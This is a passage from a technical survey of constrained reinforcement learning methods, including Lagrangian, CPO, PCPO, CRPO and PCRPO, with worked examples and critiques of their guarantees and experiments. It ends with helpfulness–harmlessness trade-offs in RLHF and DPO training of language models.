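Here J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and b is the limit. Later rewards and costs usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each time step that passes. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Linear programming solves small problems of this type when the environment's workings are known (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*), but neural policies need other methods.

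With a cost limit of 25, the robot's best policy is p = 0.5, which earns a reward of 7. If reward and safety were two objectives with no limit, every p would be Pareto optimal. The limit rules out any p above 0.5, however much reward it earns. Below 0.5, extra safety has no value, so p = 0.2 is a worse solution than p = 0.5.

Methods that look only for a common descent direction can also stop at a policy that exceeds the cost limit. At p = 0.9 the expected cost is 45, and getting under the limit requires giving up reward. The reward and cost gradients point in opposite directions, so the point is Pareto stationary and neither MGDA nor PCGrad moves from it.

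If the limit stops the agent from getting more reward, the two gradients also point in opposite directions at the best safe policy, where g_r + λg_c = 0 for some λ ≥ 0. This conflict therefore doesn't show whether a run has found that policy or is stuck at an unsafe one. To tell the two cases apart, the program has to compare the cost with the limit.

### Putting a price on violations

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. It works with the function

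L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is at least zero. At each step, the program makes two updates:

θ ← θ + η(g_r + λg_c)
λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_c − b))

The policy follows a weighted sum of the reward and safety gradients. The weight on safety, λ, rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Published versions of this update can contain sign errors. For example, the one Gu and colleagues give would lower λ while the cost is over the limit.

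PPO-Lagrangian, a common form of this method, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can usefully change the probability of an action. PPO-Lagrangian keeps PPO's objective but subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned penalty for violating the limit and notes that the change takes little code, but warns that this kind of training can oscillate.

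The oscillation arises because the multiplier adds up past violations. In the example, running fast is better when λ is below 0.12 and running slowly is better when it is above. Suppose λ starts at 0, β is 0.001 and the robot runs fast. Each update then raises λ by 0.025, so it passes 0.12 after five updates. If the policy takes another five updates to change its behaviour, λ reaches 0.25, about twice the correct value. The robot now runs slowly with zero safety cost, but λ takes six updates to fall below 0.12 again. Meanwhile, the robot gives up reward for safety it doesn't need, and then the cycle repeats.

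*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports oscillating or overshooting costs in most environments of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter, but *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) points out that too high a rate makes the agent too cautious. *Responsive Safety* takes its remedy from control engineering, adding to the multiplier a term proportional to the current violation. This term shrinks as soon as the cost falls, whereas the part accumulated from past violations takes time to come down. On a task with a four-legged robot, the added term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits shown.

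The problem is still open. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a well-known difficulty even with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more complex controller that includes both earlier update rules as special cases, but tests it only in simulation.

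The starting value of λ matters as well. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on simple tasks, the agent stayed within the limit but earned substantially less reward. They also tried starting at 0 on a task where a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle wider than the safe area. The cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run properly. The cost then spiked because the task now required a larger λ, and the updates could not raise it quickly enough.

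A fixed λ worked no better on that task. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred a very high safety cost, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The two-speed robot behaves the same way, always running fast if λ is fixed below 0.12 and always running slowly if it is fixed above that.

### Building the limit into each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues propose, computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update. It chooses the step d that solves a local version of the whole problem:

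maximise g_r · d subject to J_c − g_c · d ≤ b and ½ d · Hd ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, because predictions from gradients are reliable only near the current policy. The permitted area around the current policy is called the trust region. The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. The program then checks the proposed step against sampled estimates and shortens it if necessary.

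If the cost is far over the limit, there may be no step within the trust region that brings it back under. In that case, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), from Yang and colleagues, updates the policy in two steps. The first takes the best reward step within the trust region, ignoring the cost limit. If the resulting policy's predicted cost is over the limit, the second step moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within it. This second step always has a solution as long as the cost gradient is not zero. *CSPO* (2026) describes this update as simpler than CPO's, but says it deals with the limit only after the reward step.

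PCPO and PCGrad both use projection, but PCPO projects a policy onto the set of acceptable policies, while PCGrad projects one gradient against another. To see the difference, let g_r = (4, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), as in the running example, let H be the identity matrix, and let the trust region allow steps of length 1. The last column shows the result of scaling g_r to length 1 and removing the part that conflicts with g_c, as GEM does to protect a past task.

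| Cost minus limit | CPO step | PCPO step | Reward gradient projected against g_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −0.5 | (0.91, 0.41) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | no solution, so (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Projecting the reward gradient gives the same step in every row because it depends only on the gradients. This step gives up reward even when the cost is below the limit, and it does not lower the cost when the agent is over the limit. PCGrad also adds a projected safety gradient, which lowers the cost, but by an amount that also doesn't depend on the limit. PCPO matches gradient projection only when the cost is exactly at the limit. In the last row, PCPO's step brings the cost back to the limit, to first order, but is longer than the trust region allows.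 CPO's step stays inside the trust region and removes only part of the violation.

Both methods have a guarantee for a single update. If the current policy is within the limit, the next one's cost is at most

b + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a weak promise for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the setting that Yang and colleagues used, the cost could exceed the limit by 140 times ε. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) adds that approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, which may not always work well.

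In experiments, the violations were much smaller than the bound allows. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on all their tasks, while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. On most tasks, they had built in a safety margin by adding the predicted risk of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. Yang and colleagues reported that on robot and traffic-control tasks, PCPO had on average 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than CPO and the other methods they tested. They ran each method only five times per task.

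### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) limits the cost without a multiplier. At each step, the program estimates the cost. If the estimate is at most the limit b plus a small tolerance, the program updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower the cost. If several costs are over their limits, it may choose any one of them to lower.

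CRPO switches immediately, whereas a multiplier can take many steps to fall back to zero after a violation ends. On two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, CRPO held the costs almost exactly at their limits. It also got under the limits much faster than a Lagrangian method, even though Xu and colleagues had tuned that method's multiplier step size. They found that CRPO's results changed little across a wide range of tolerances.

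CRPO also has an unusually strong guarantee. After T steps, the program picks one policy at random from the candidates, which are the policies at which it took a reward step. The expected reward of this policy falls short of the best safe policy's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, and its cost exceeds the limit by at most a similar amount. The cost bound holds because every candidate passed the test before its reward step, so its cost can exceed the limit only by the tolerance plus the estimation error. The theorem sets the tolerance to shrink in proportion to 1/√T. For the reward bound, Xu and colleagues show that either the run contains many reward steps or the candidates earn, on average, at least as much reward as the best safe policy.

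The guarantee covers policies that store a separate number for every state and action, and wide two-layer networks. It also assumes the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to allow for how the parameters affect the action probabilities. For the networks, an extra error shrinks only as the eighth root of the width, so halving it takes roughly 256 times as many hidden units. The guarantee does not cover the last policy of a run, which a reward step may have just pushed over the limit.

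Near the limit, CRPO tends to swing back and forth. With g_r = (4, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), one reward step of size η raises the cost by 4η, and each cost step lowers it by only 2η. The program therefore needs two cost steps to undo the damage of one reward step, and these lose half of the 16η of reward it gained. The three steps add up to η times

(4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2),

which is the reward gradient projected against g_c. To first order, then, CRPO gets to the same place as gradient projection, but it takes three steps and crosses the limit on the way. This swing is the weakness that Gu and colleagues set out to fix.

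### Why randomising helps

Where the Pareto front bends inwards, a weighted sum can miss balanced solutions, but choosing randomly between the extreme solutions can give better results on average than the balanced ones. In reinforcement learning, a single policy can mix solutions this way because policies can choose actions at random.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this fact to prove that a constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which is the discounted share of time the agent spends on each pair of state and action. The argument has three steps:

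1. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the occupation measure.
2. The set of all possible occupation measures is convex, so the average of any two belongs to some policy.
3. That policy's reward and cost are therefore the averages of the other two policies' rewards and costs, which means the front cannot bend inwards.

In each state, the policy in step 2 has to average the two policies' action probabilities, giving more weight to whichever policy visits that state more often.

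For each λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. It is never below the best reward within the limit, because the penalty of a policy within the limit is zero or negative. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of d(λ) and that best reward. For the two-speed robot,

d(λ) = max(10 − 50λ, 4) + 25λ,

which is lowest at λ = 0.12, where it equals 7. This is also what the best mixed policy earns, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to choose one speed for good, the best it could do within the limit would be 4, leaving a gap of 3.

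The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and Slater's condition, which holds if some policy keeps every cost strictly under its limit. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on a similar condition to keep the multipliers bounded. If no policy met the limit, the violation would never end and λ would rise forever. The theorem is not obvious, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) emphasises.

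Under these assumptions, limits and weights trace the same Pareto front, so inward bends are no reason to prefer gradient manipulation to a weighted sum. But knowing the right weight may not be enough to find the right policy. At λ = 0.12, L equals 7 for every p, so maximising L does not favour p = 0.5 over other values, including p = 1, where the safety cost is twice the limit. The limit also applies only to the average cost. Under the best policy, half of the episodes have a cost of 50, which may be unacceptable if a single bad episode does real harm.

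### What remains difficult with neural policies

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap stays small if the network can approximate every policy closely. If the approximation error is ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.99 multiplies the error in this bound by 100. They concede that the usual networks don't meet this condition. Such a network typically outputs the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution for each movement, so in a given state it can vary around one speed but can't choose at random between two separate speeds.

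The theory also assumes that for every multiplier, training finds a policy that nearly maximizes L. Nobody can normally check this for a neural network. Paternain and colleagues tested both difficulties in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Forcing neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities widened the gap, and with very coarse sharing the agent could not learn a successful policy.

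The gap can also return when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities, where the gap stays above zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. A robot that must stay safe on floors of unknown slipperiness could face this problem, and even the best multiplier might then not lead to the best safe policy.

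## What does gradient manipulation add to safe reinforcement learning?

Near the cost limit, CRPO keeps switching between reward steps and cost steps that partly undo each other. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues proposed PCRPO, which adds a buffer zone around the limit and combines the two gradients inside it, much as PCGrad does. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) surveys the field and describes PCRPO as the method that deals most directly with conflict between reward and safety. Related methods deal with conflict among several rewards or several safety limits.

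### How PCRPO works

Two slack values, h+ and h−, set the edges of the buffer. With a cost limit of b, the program estimates the cost at each update and applies one of three rules:

- If the cost is above b + h+, it moves along g_c, which lowers cost.
- If the cost is below b + h−, it moves along g_r, which raises reward.
- If the cost is in between, it moves along the average of the two gradients. If they conflict, it first projects each one against the other.

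The average of the two projected gradients is half of PCGrad's sum, so it points in the same direction. PCGrad projects both gradients, although Gu and colleagues describe it as projecting only one.

For example, let the limit be 25, with slack values of 5 and −5, and let g_r = (4, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1). The changes below are first-order estimates, in multiples of the step size.

| Estimated cost | Step along | Change in reward | Change in cost |
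|---|---|---|---|
| above 30 | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| between 20 and 30 | (1, 1.5) | +4 | −0.5 |
| below 20 | (4, 0) | +16 | +4 |

If both slack values are zero, the buffer disappears and PCRPO switches as CRPO does. If the buffer is wide enough to include every possible cost, PCRPO becomes PCGrad with two objectives and the limit has no effect.

The buffer makes sense because a conflict matters most near the cost limit. When the cost is far below the limit, the agent can take a step that raises it without exceeding the limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also focuses on conflict near an active limit, where following the reward gradient would increase the cost.

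### Separating the slack from the projection

PCRPO differs from CRPO in both the buffer and the projection, so comparing the two methods does not show which change helps. Testing a version that keeps the buffer but uses the plain average of the gradients instead of the projection would separate the two effects. For the gradients above, the plain average is (1.5, 0.5), which raises the cost by 1 per step.

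If the gradients stay fixed and contain no noise, each method settles into a repeating cycle:

- CRPO takes one reward step and then two cost steps, staying near the limit.
- The buffer with a plain average drifts up to its upper edge, where it takes one cost step for every two average steps.
- PCRPO drifts down to its lower edge, where it takes one reward step for every eight projected steps.

| Method | Cost stays near | Reward gained per step | Reward gained per step, if all steps have length 1 |
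|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 25 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Buffer with plain average | 30 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| PCRPO | 20 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

In this example, the buffer alone helps only if the steps have equal length, and it leaves the cost above the limit. Projection helps more because the agent no longer needs steps that reduce reward to lower the cost. With PCRPO, the cost still crosses an edge of the buffer repeatedly, but that edge is below the limit.

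The result depends on g_r being much longer than g_c. If the gradients had equal lengths, the plain average would improve both objectives, and projection would only lengthen the step. Any change in direction would then come from the buffer. Running the plain-average version with the same slack values as PCRPO could separate the effects of projection and the buffer.

### Is a longer step more balanced?

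Gu and colleagues argue for projection partly by claiming that the projected combination is always longer than the plain average. This is false when the gradients have very different lengths. For example, g_r = (10, 0) and g_c = (−0.9, 0.436) conflict strongly. Their plain average is (4.55, 0.218), with a length of about 4.6. After projection, the average is about (0.95, 2.18), with a length of only about 2.4.

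Yu and colleagues' theorem about when a PCGrad step beats a plain one uses a number ξ, which is the squared length of the projected sum divided by that of the plain sum. Projection therefore lengthens the step only when ξ is above 1. When the angle between the gradients is 135 degrees, projection shortens the step once one gradient is more than about four times as long as the other. The theorem's curvature condition can hold only if ξ is at most 1, so the theorem never covers a case where projection lengthens the step.

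Length is also a poor measure of balance, which has to be judged by comparing an update's inner products with each gradient. In the counterexample, the plain average has inner products of 45.5 with g_r and about −4.0 with g_c, so it gains a lot of reward but raises the cost. The projected average is shorter, but its inner products are 9.5 and about 0.1, so it improves both reward and safety. A larger learning rate can lengthen any step, and a trust region can remove differences in length.

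### Where PCRPO can stop

PCRPO can stop at a policy that breaks the limit. In the earlier example of a robot that runs fast with probability p, the expected reward is 4 + 6p and the expected cost is 50p. The two gradients always point in opposite directions, so both projections are zero inside the buffer.

With a limit of 25 and slack values of 5 and −5, a run starting at p = 0.9 takes cost steps until p falls to about 0.6. Training stops there with a cost of about 30, still above the limit. A run starting at p = 0.1 takes reward steps until p reaches about 0.4. It stops there with a reward of about 6.4, although the best policy within the limit, at p = 0.5, has a reward of 7. CRPO would keep switching around p = 0.5 and get closer to the best policy.

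Gu and colleagues analyze the convergence of PCRPO. Any proof that the method reaches the best safe policy must rule out cases like this one by assumption, because the method can stop at any Pareto-stationary policy inside the buffer. Setting h+ to zero or less would at least keep these stopping points within the limit. Shrinking the buffer during training would bring them closer to the limit, but it would also bring back CRPO's switching.

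### The PCRPO experiments

Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark they built from robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Training ignored the safety cost for the first 640,000 steps, so the policies had learned to earn reward before safety mattered. The experiment therefore tests how well each method corrects an unsafe policy, but not whether either could keep an agent safe while it learns from scratch.

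They also compared PCRPO with PCPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CUP (constrained update projection) on two velocity tasks from Omnisafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Like PCPO, CUP updates the policy by projection. They report that PCRPO balanced reward and safety better than the baselines, and they tested different slack values.

The evidence for a general advantage is limited. The paper reports its results only as graphs and doesn't state the number of random seeds, so it is hard to compare the differences with the variation between runs. Each new slack value is also another setting to tune. A comparison would be fairer if the Lagrangian methods and CRPO were tuned to a similar extent, including a search over CRPO's tolerance, which changes when it switches.

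### Capping the weight on reward

An earlier method, gradient-adaptive constrained policy optimisation (GCPO), starts from MGDA. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with using MGDA for safety. It improves reward and cost at equal rates, and it does not give up reward when the cost is over the limit.

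GCPO addresses these problems in two steps:

1. It divides each gradient by its squared length before applying MGDA, which gives PCGrad's direction when the two conflict.
2. It caps the weight on the rescaled reward gradient at t and gives the remaining weight to safety. It lowers t if the cost is not improving enough, and raises t if the reward has not improved for a certain number of epochs.

For g_r = (4, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), the rescaled gradients are (0.25, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the weight on reward is about 0.77. The combined vector is (0.077, 0.115), which raises reward and lowers cost. Capping the reward weight at 0.4 changes the vector to (−0.2, 0.3), which lowers both reward and cost. GCPO can therefore move away from a Pareto-stationary policy that exceeds the cost limit, where MGDA would stop.

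Zhou and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the improvement in safety. They describe this bound as increasing with t, but under their formula it rises as t falls when the gradients conflict. The method depends on this inverse relationship, since it lowers t to improve safety.

They tested GCPO on three tasks from Safety Gym, each at two levels of difficulty. The agent had to reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives average cost and reward on three of the six versions.

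| Method | Goal, level 1 | Goal, level 2 | Push, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | cost 25.5, reward 17.0 | cost 25.3, reward 5.5 | cost 26.3, reward 4.2 |
| CPO | cost 42.5, reward 23.2 | cost 60.1, reward 14.4 | cost 38.9, reward 7.2 |
| MGDA | cost 40.2, reward 25.6 | cost 60.9, reward 7.3 | cost 16.9, reward 0.8 |
| GCPO without the cap | cost 45.2, reward 17.9 | cost 42.5, reward 2.2 | cost 31.1, reward 1.4 |
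| GCPO | cost 23.1, reward 21.9 | cost 20.8, reward 8.4 | cost 17.2, reward 2.4 |

GCPO was the only method to stay within the limit on all six versions. Each method had five training runs. However, Zhou and colleagues count any policy over the limit as worse than any policy within it, and some of the failures were narrow. On the first push task, TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), exceeded the limit by about 5% and earned 75% more reward than GCPO.

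In these tests, resolving conflict between the gradients was not enough to make the agent safe. Without the cap, GCPO uses a PCGrad-like direction when the gradients conflict but doesn't account for the limit, and it exceeded the limit on all six tasks. With the cap but without the rescaling, it stayed within the limit on three of them.

The uncapped version also earned less reward on every task, which is surprising because the cap is meant to sacrifice reward for safety. This may be because uncapped runs stall at Pareto-stationary policies and the cap prevents this, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

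With the cost limit raised to 50, GCPO again met it on every task. On the easier goal task, GCPO earned a reward of 25.3 at a cost of 41, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 25.1 at a cost of only 26, so using more of the allowed cost does not necessarily add much reward.

### Several safety limits at once

A self-driving car may have to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. Yao and colleagues point out that combining such limits can cause two problems for Lagrangian training. If two limits push the policy in nearly the same direction, adding their gradients can overcount the danger and make the agent too cautious. If they push in opposing directions, the agent can get stuck before it has explored enough to find a good policy.

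Their method, gradient shaping (GradS), selects a single safety gradient for each update:

1. It multiplies each safety gradient by its Lagrange multiplier, shuffles the list and puts the first gradient in a candidate set.
2. It goes through the others in order and adds a gradient to the set only if its cosine similarity with every gradient already there lies between a negative and a positive threshold.
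3. It picks one gradient from the set at random and multiplies it by the size of the set divided by the total number of limits.

Suppose the lane and collision gradients nearly agree, but the minimum-speed gradient conflicts with the lane gradient. If the lane gradient comes first, GradS skips the other two and uses one third of the lane gradient. If the minimum-speed gradient comes first, GradS skips the lane gradient. Over many updates, each limit has a chance to influence the policy.

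GradS does not change the reward gradient, so it does not resolve conflict between reward and safety. It discards whole safety gradients for one update, whereas PCGrad would keep them all and remove only the parts that oppose each other.

Yao and colleagues compared GradS with three other ways of choosing the safety gradient: adding all the gradients, picking one at random, and picking the one whose limit the agent violates most. They ran each method with four Lagrangian algorithms, using five seeds per combination. The table shows the averages over the four algorithms for a simulated drone that earns reward for flying in a circle. Cost is the worst violation as a multiple of the limit, so a value above 1 means the drone broke at least one limit.

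| Choice of safety gradient | Two limits that tend to agree | Three limits, two of which tend to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GradS | reward 367, cost 0.92 | reward 551, cost 1.01 |
| All added | reward 230, cost 0.84 | reward 312, cost 1.75 |
| One at random | reward 425, cost 2.21 | reward 633, cost 3.06 |
| Most violated | reward 242, cost 0.84 | reward 314, cost 1.70 |

GradS earned much more reward than the cautious methods while staying close to the limits. Its advantage was less consistent on other tasks. For a rolling ball with two limits, GradS and the most-violated rule earned nearly the same reward. GradS averaged 250, and the four results in the table for the most-violated rule average 251, although the paper prints their average as 201. For a car that had to reach a goal under two limits, random selection did slightly better than GradS on both reward and cost, but the differences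 were small compared with the variation between seeds.

The convergence theorem adds little support. It bounds the squared length of the shaped safety gradient, but one term in the bound grows with the number of gradients GradS removes and does not shrink with more training. If GradS removes one gradient per step on average, this term alone equals the largest squared length that the assumptions allow for any one safety gradient, so the bound is not useful. Yao and colleagues see the remaining error as helpful because it may stop the agent from getting stuck, but the theorem does not prove this benefit or show that the final policy meets its safety limits.

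### Several rewards under a safety limit

Some agents have to balance several tasks while staying within a safety limit. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) handles these two problems in separate steps. Its method, CR-MOPO (constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimisation), switches between reward steps and cost steps as CRPO does, but its reward steps use a version of CAGrad adapted to policies to combine several reward gradients.

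For policies that store a separate number for every state and action, they prove the same kind of bound on cost as CRPO's. The guarantee on rewards is weaker than it looks, because it bounds the shortfall from the best safe policy only under the reward weights that make that shortfall smallest. That choice puts all the weight on the reward with the smallest shortfall, so the policy could do badly on all the others and still satisfy the bound.

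In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated runner must reach a target speed while saving energy, and it incurs a cost for holding its head at the wrong height. In several other tasks, the "safety" cost measures energy use, so those tests show whether a method can meet a limit but reveal little about whether it can avoid danger. The paper prints some of these energy costs with a minus sign, probably by mistake, since a negative cost could never exceed the positive limits.

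Gu and colleagues compared CR-MOPO with LP3, a DeepMind method that uses Lagrange multipliers. Both methods trained a simulated walker with a cost limit of 1.5 per step. CR-MOPO earned more than 800 for movement, compared with about 250 for LP3, and more than 600 for height, compared with about 800 for LP3. Neither method dominates on this task because each did better on one reward, although Gu and colleagues call their results significantly better. On a humanoid task, CR-MOPO matched LP3 on one reward and earned about 600 on the other, compared with about 300 for LP3.

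They also tried treating the cost as an extra objective while keeping the limit, to move the agent well inside the safe region so that it would need fewer corrections. Both versions did better than CRPO on the running task, according to the graphs. As with PCRPO, most of these experiments ignored safety at first, here for 40 epochs of 16,000 steps each.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes CoMOGA (constrained multi-objective gradient aggregator), which handles rewards and cost limits in the same calculation by turning every reward into a constraint. CoMOGA finds the smallest step that improves each reward by a required amount and keeps every predicted cost within its limit. The required amount is the most that the reward could improve within the trust region, multiplied by the weight the user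 gives that reward. CoMOGA then shortens the step if it would leave the trust region. If a cost is already over its limit, CoMOGA leaves the rewards out of the calculation and takes a recovery step.

With one reward and one cost, gradient manipulation adds little to CPO. For example, if g_r = (4, 0), g_c = (−1, 1) and the trust region has radius 1, the smallest suitable step at the cost limit is (1, 1). CoMOGA shortens this to (0.71, 0.71), which is the same step CPO takes. CoMOGA adds more when there are several rewards to balance. Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version converges to a Pareto-optimal safe policy in problems with finitely many states and actions, and report that CoMOGA met the cost limits on all their tasks.

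### Checking the curvature and adjusting the blend

*CAPO* (Liu, Mohit and Easwaran, 2026), a two-page student abstract, aims to prevent reward steps from raising the cost at all. If the cost is over the limit, CAPO takes a cost step. Otherwise, it uses slopes and curvature to predict how a reward step would change the cost. If it predicts an increase, it multiplies the step by k = −2a/q, capped at 1. Here a is the first-order change in cost, −g_r · g_c, and q is g_r · Hg_r, where H is the matrix of the cost's second derivatives.

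The formula chooses k so that the predicted change in cost, ka + ½k²q, is zero. But it works only when the gradients do not conflict:

| First-order change a | Curvature term q | Multiplier k after the cap | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 16 | 0.5 | reward rises, predicted cost unchanged |
| 4 | 16 | −0.5 | reward falls, predicted cost unchanged |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | reward rises, predicted cost rises by 2 |

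In the second row, the agent gives up reward and gains no safety, so doing nothing would be better. In the third row, the cap leaves the original step unchanged. Multiplying g_r by a number cannot turn it towards a safer direction, so CAPO does not resolve a first-order conflict the way projection does.

Liu and colleagues tested CAPO on one Safety Gym task and compared it only with CPO, not with CRPO, whose switching CAPO is meant to fix. CAPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 less often than CPO but earned less reward throughout training. The figures do not show whether CPO with a lower cost limit would have given a similar trade-off.

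*KFCPO* (2025) is more similar to PCRPO. It projects the reward and cost gradients if they conflict, then blends them with weights that depend on how close the cost is to the limit. Reward gets most of the weight when the cost is well below the limit, and safety gets more as the cost rises. The update therefore changes gradually, rather than abruptly as it does at the edges of PCRPO's buffer. The final step can still have a small component that raises the cost, because the weighting can shift the blend back towards reward. KFCPO also approximates the natural policy gradient, so a comparison with other methods would have to separate the effect of that approximation from the effect of the blending.

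*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* uses a version of MGDA during data collection to choose which actions the agent tries. It looks for changes to the action that are expected to increase reward and reduce cost, so the inner products concern the action rather than the policy's parameters. This can make exploration safer, but the later policy update still needs a separate way to handle the cost limit.

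### Why rare costs make conflict hard to measure

All the methods that test for conflict depend on estimated gradients. A safety gradient is especially hard to estimate when accidents are rare, because most episodes contain no information about what causes them.

Suppose an agent has an accident in 1% of episodes and the program collects 20 episodes for each update. About 82% of updates will include no accidents. Without a learned estimate of cost, the measured safety gradient in those updates is zero, so the program finds no conflict, however strong the true one is. In most of the remaining updates, the whole estimate comes from a single episode. The policy gradient makes every action in that episode less likely, including the many that had nothing to do with the accident.

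Using the same episodes to estimate both gradients adds another error. For one episode, let R be its total reward, C its total cost, and s the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. The episode contributes Rs to the estimate of g_r and −Cs to the estimate of g_c. The inner product of these two contributions is

−RC|s|²,

which is negative whenever R and C are positive. The calculation therefore counts the episode as evidence of conflict even if the accident was pure chance. With many parameters, the vectors s from different episodes can be nearly at right angles, so this one term may determine the sign of the whole estimate.

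Subtracting the expected reward from R does not fully solve the problem. The same accident then looks like conflict if the episode earned more reward than expected and like agreement if it earned less. Estimating the two gradients from separate episodes would remove this error, but it would require more data, and accidents would still be rare.

Estimating the sign of the inner product can require a lot of data. Suppose that each accident gives an independent estimate of the inner product, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is five times the true value. One accident then gives the correct sign about 58% of the time. Averaging over 25 accidents raises this to 84%, but if 1% of episodes have an accident, observing 25 takes about 2,500 episodes.

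Projection makes the step depend on the sign of this unreliable inner product. A Lagrangian update also uses a noisy safety gradient, but its multiplier comes from past costs, not from the angle between the current gradients. Random errors are therefore more likely to average out. *Safe and Balanced* reduces the bias by averaging the gradient weights over time. This helps with ordinary noise but adds no information about accidents the program has not encountered.

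Rules based on the limit also need a reliable estimate of the cost. If half of a robot's episodes have a cost of 50 and the rest have none, its average cost is 25. An estimate of that average from 20 episodes has a standard error of about 5.6, which is more than PCRPO's slack of 5 in the earlier example. If a policy were exactly at the limit, its estimated cost would often fall outside the buffer by chance, and the program would switch to a pure reward or cost step.

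Most of the experiments described here do not test the hardest version of this problem, where costs are rare. A Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 25 lets the agent incur cost many times in an episode, so even a small sample contains many costly events. The results may not carry over to a robot whose only important cost is a serious collision once in every thousand episodes.

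## Does it help language models to be both helpful and harmless?

Safety gradients are easier to estimate for language models than for rare accidents in robotics, because a learned scorer can rate every answer for harm, while a robot may run a thousand episodes without a serious collision. However, the scorer becomes the weak point, because its accuracy limits how safe training can make the answers.

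Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most clearly when someone makes a dangerous request. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and full instructions are the reverse.

### Training from preferences

Most training of this kind starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its loss for one comparison is

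−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The language model is the policy, and a method such as PPO trains it to earn high scores. A penalty on drifting from the starting model discourages it from exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For each comparison, let

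z = β × (change in log-probability of preferred answer − change in log-probability of other answer),

where β is a positive constant and both changes are relative to the starting model. The loss is −log σ(z). Training starts with z = 0 and a loss of 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.22.

With two objectives, each pair of answers has one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If the labels disagree, the two losses are −log σ(z) and −log σ(−z), and their gradients point in opposite directions whatever the model's parameters are. No method can improve both losses on that pair. A weighted sum with weight w on helpfulness is lowest where σ(z) = w, so changing w can reach every trade-off for that pair.

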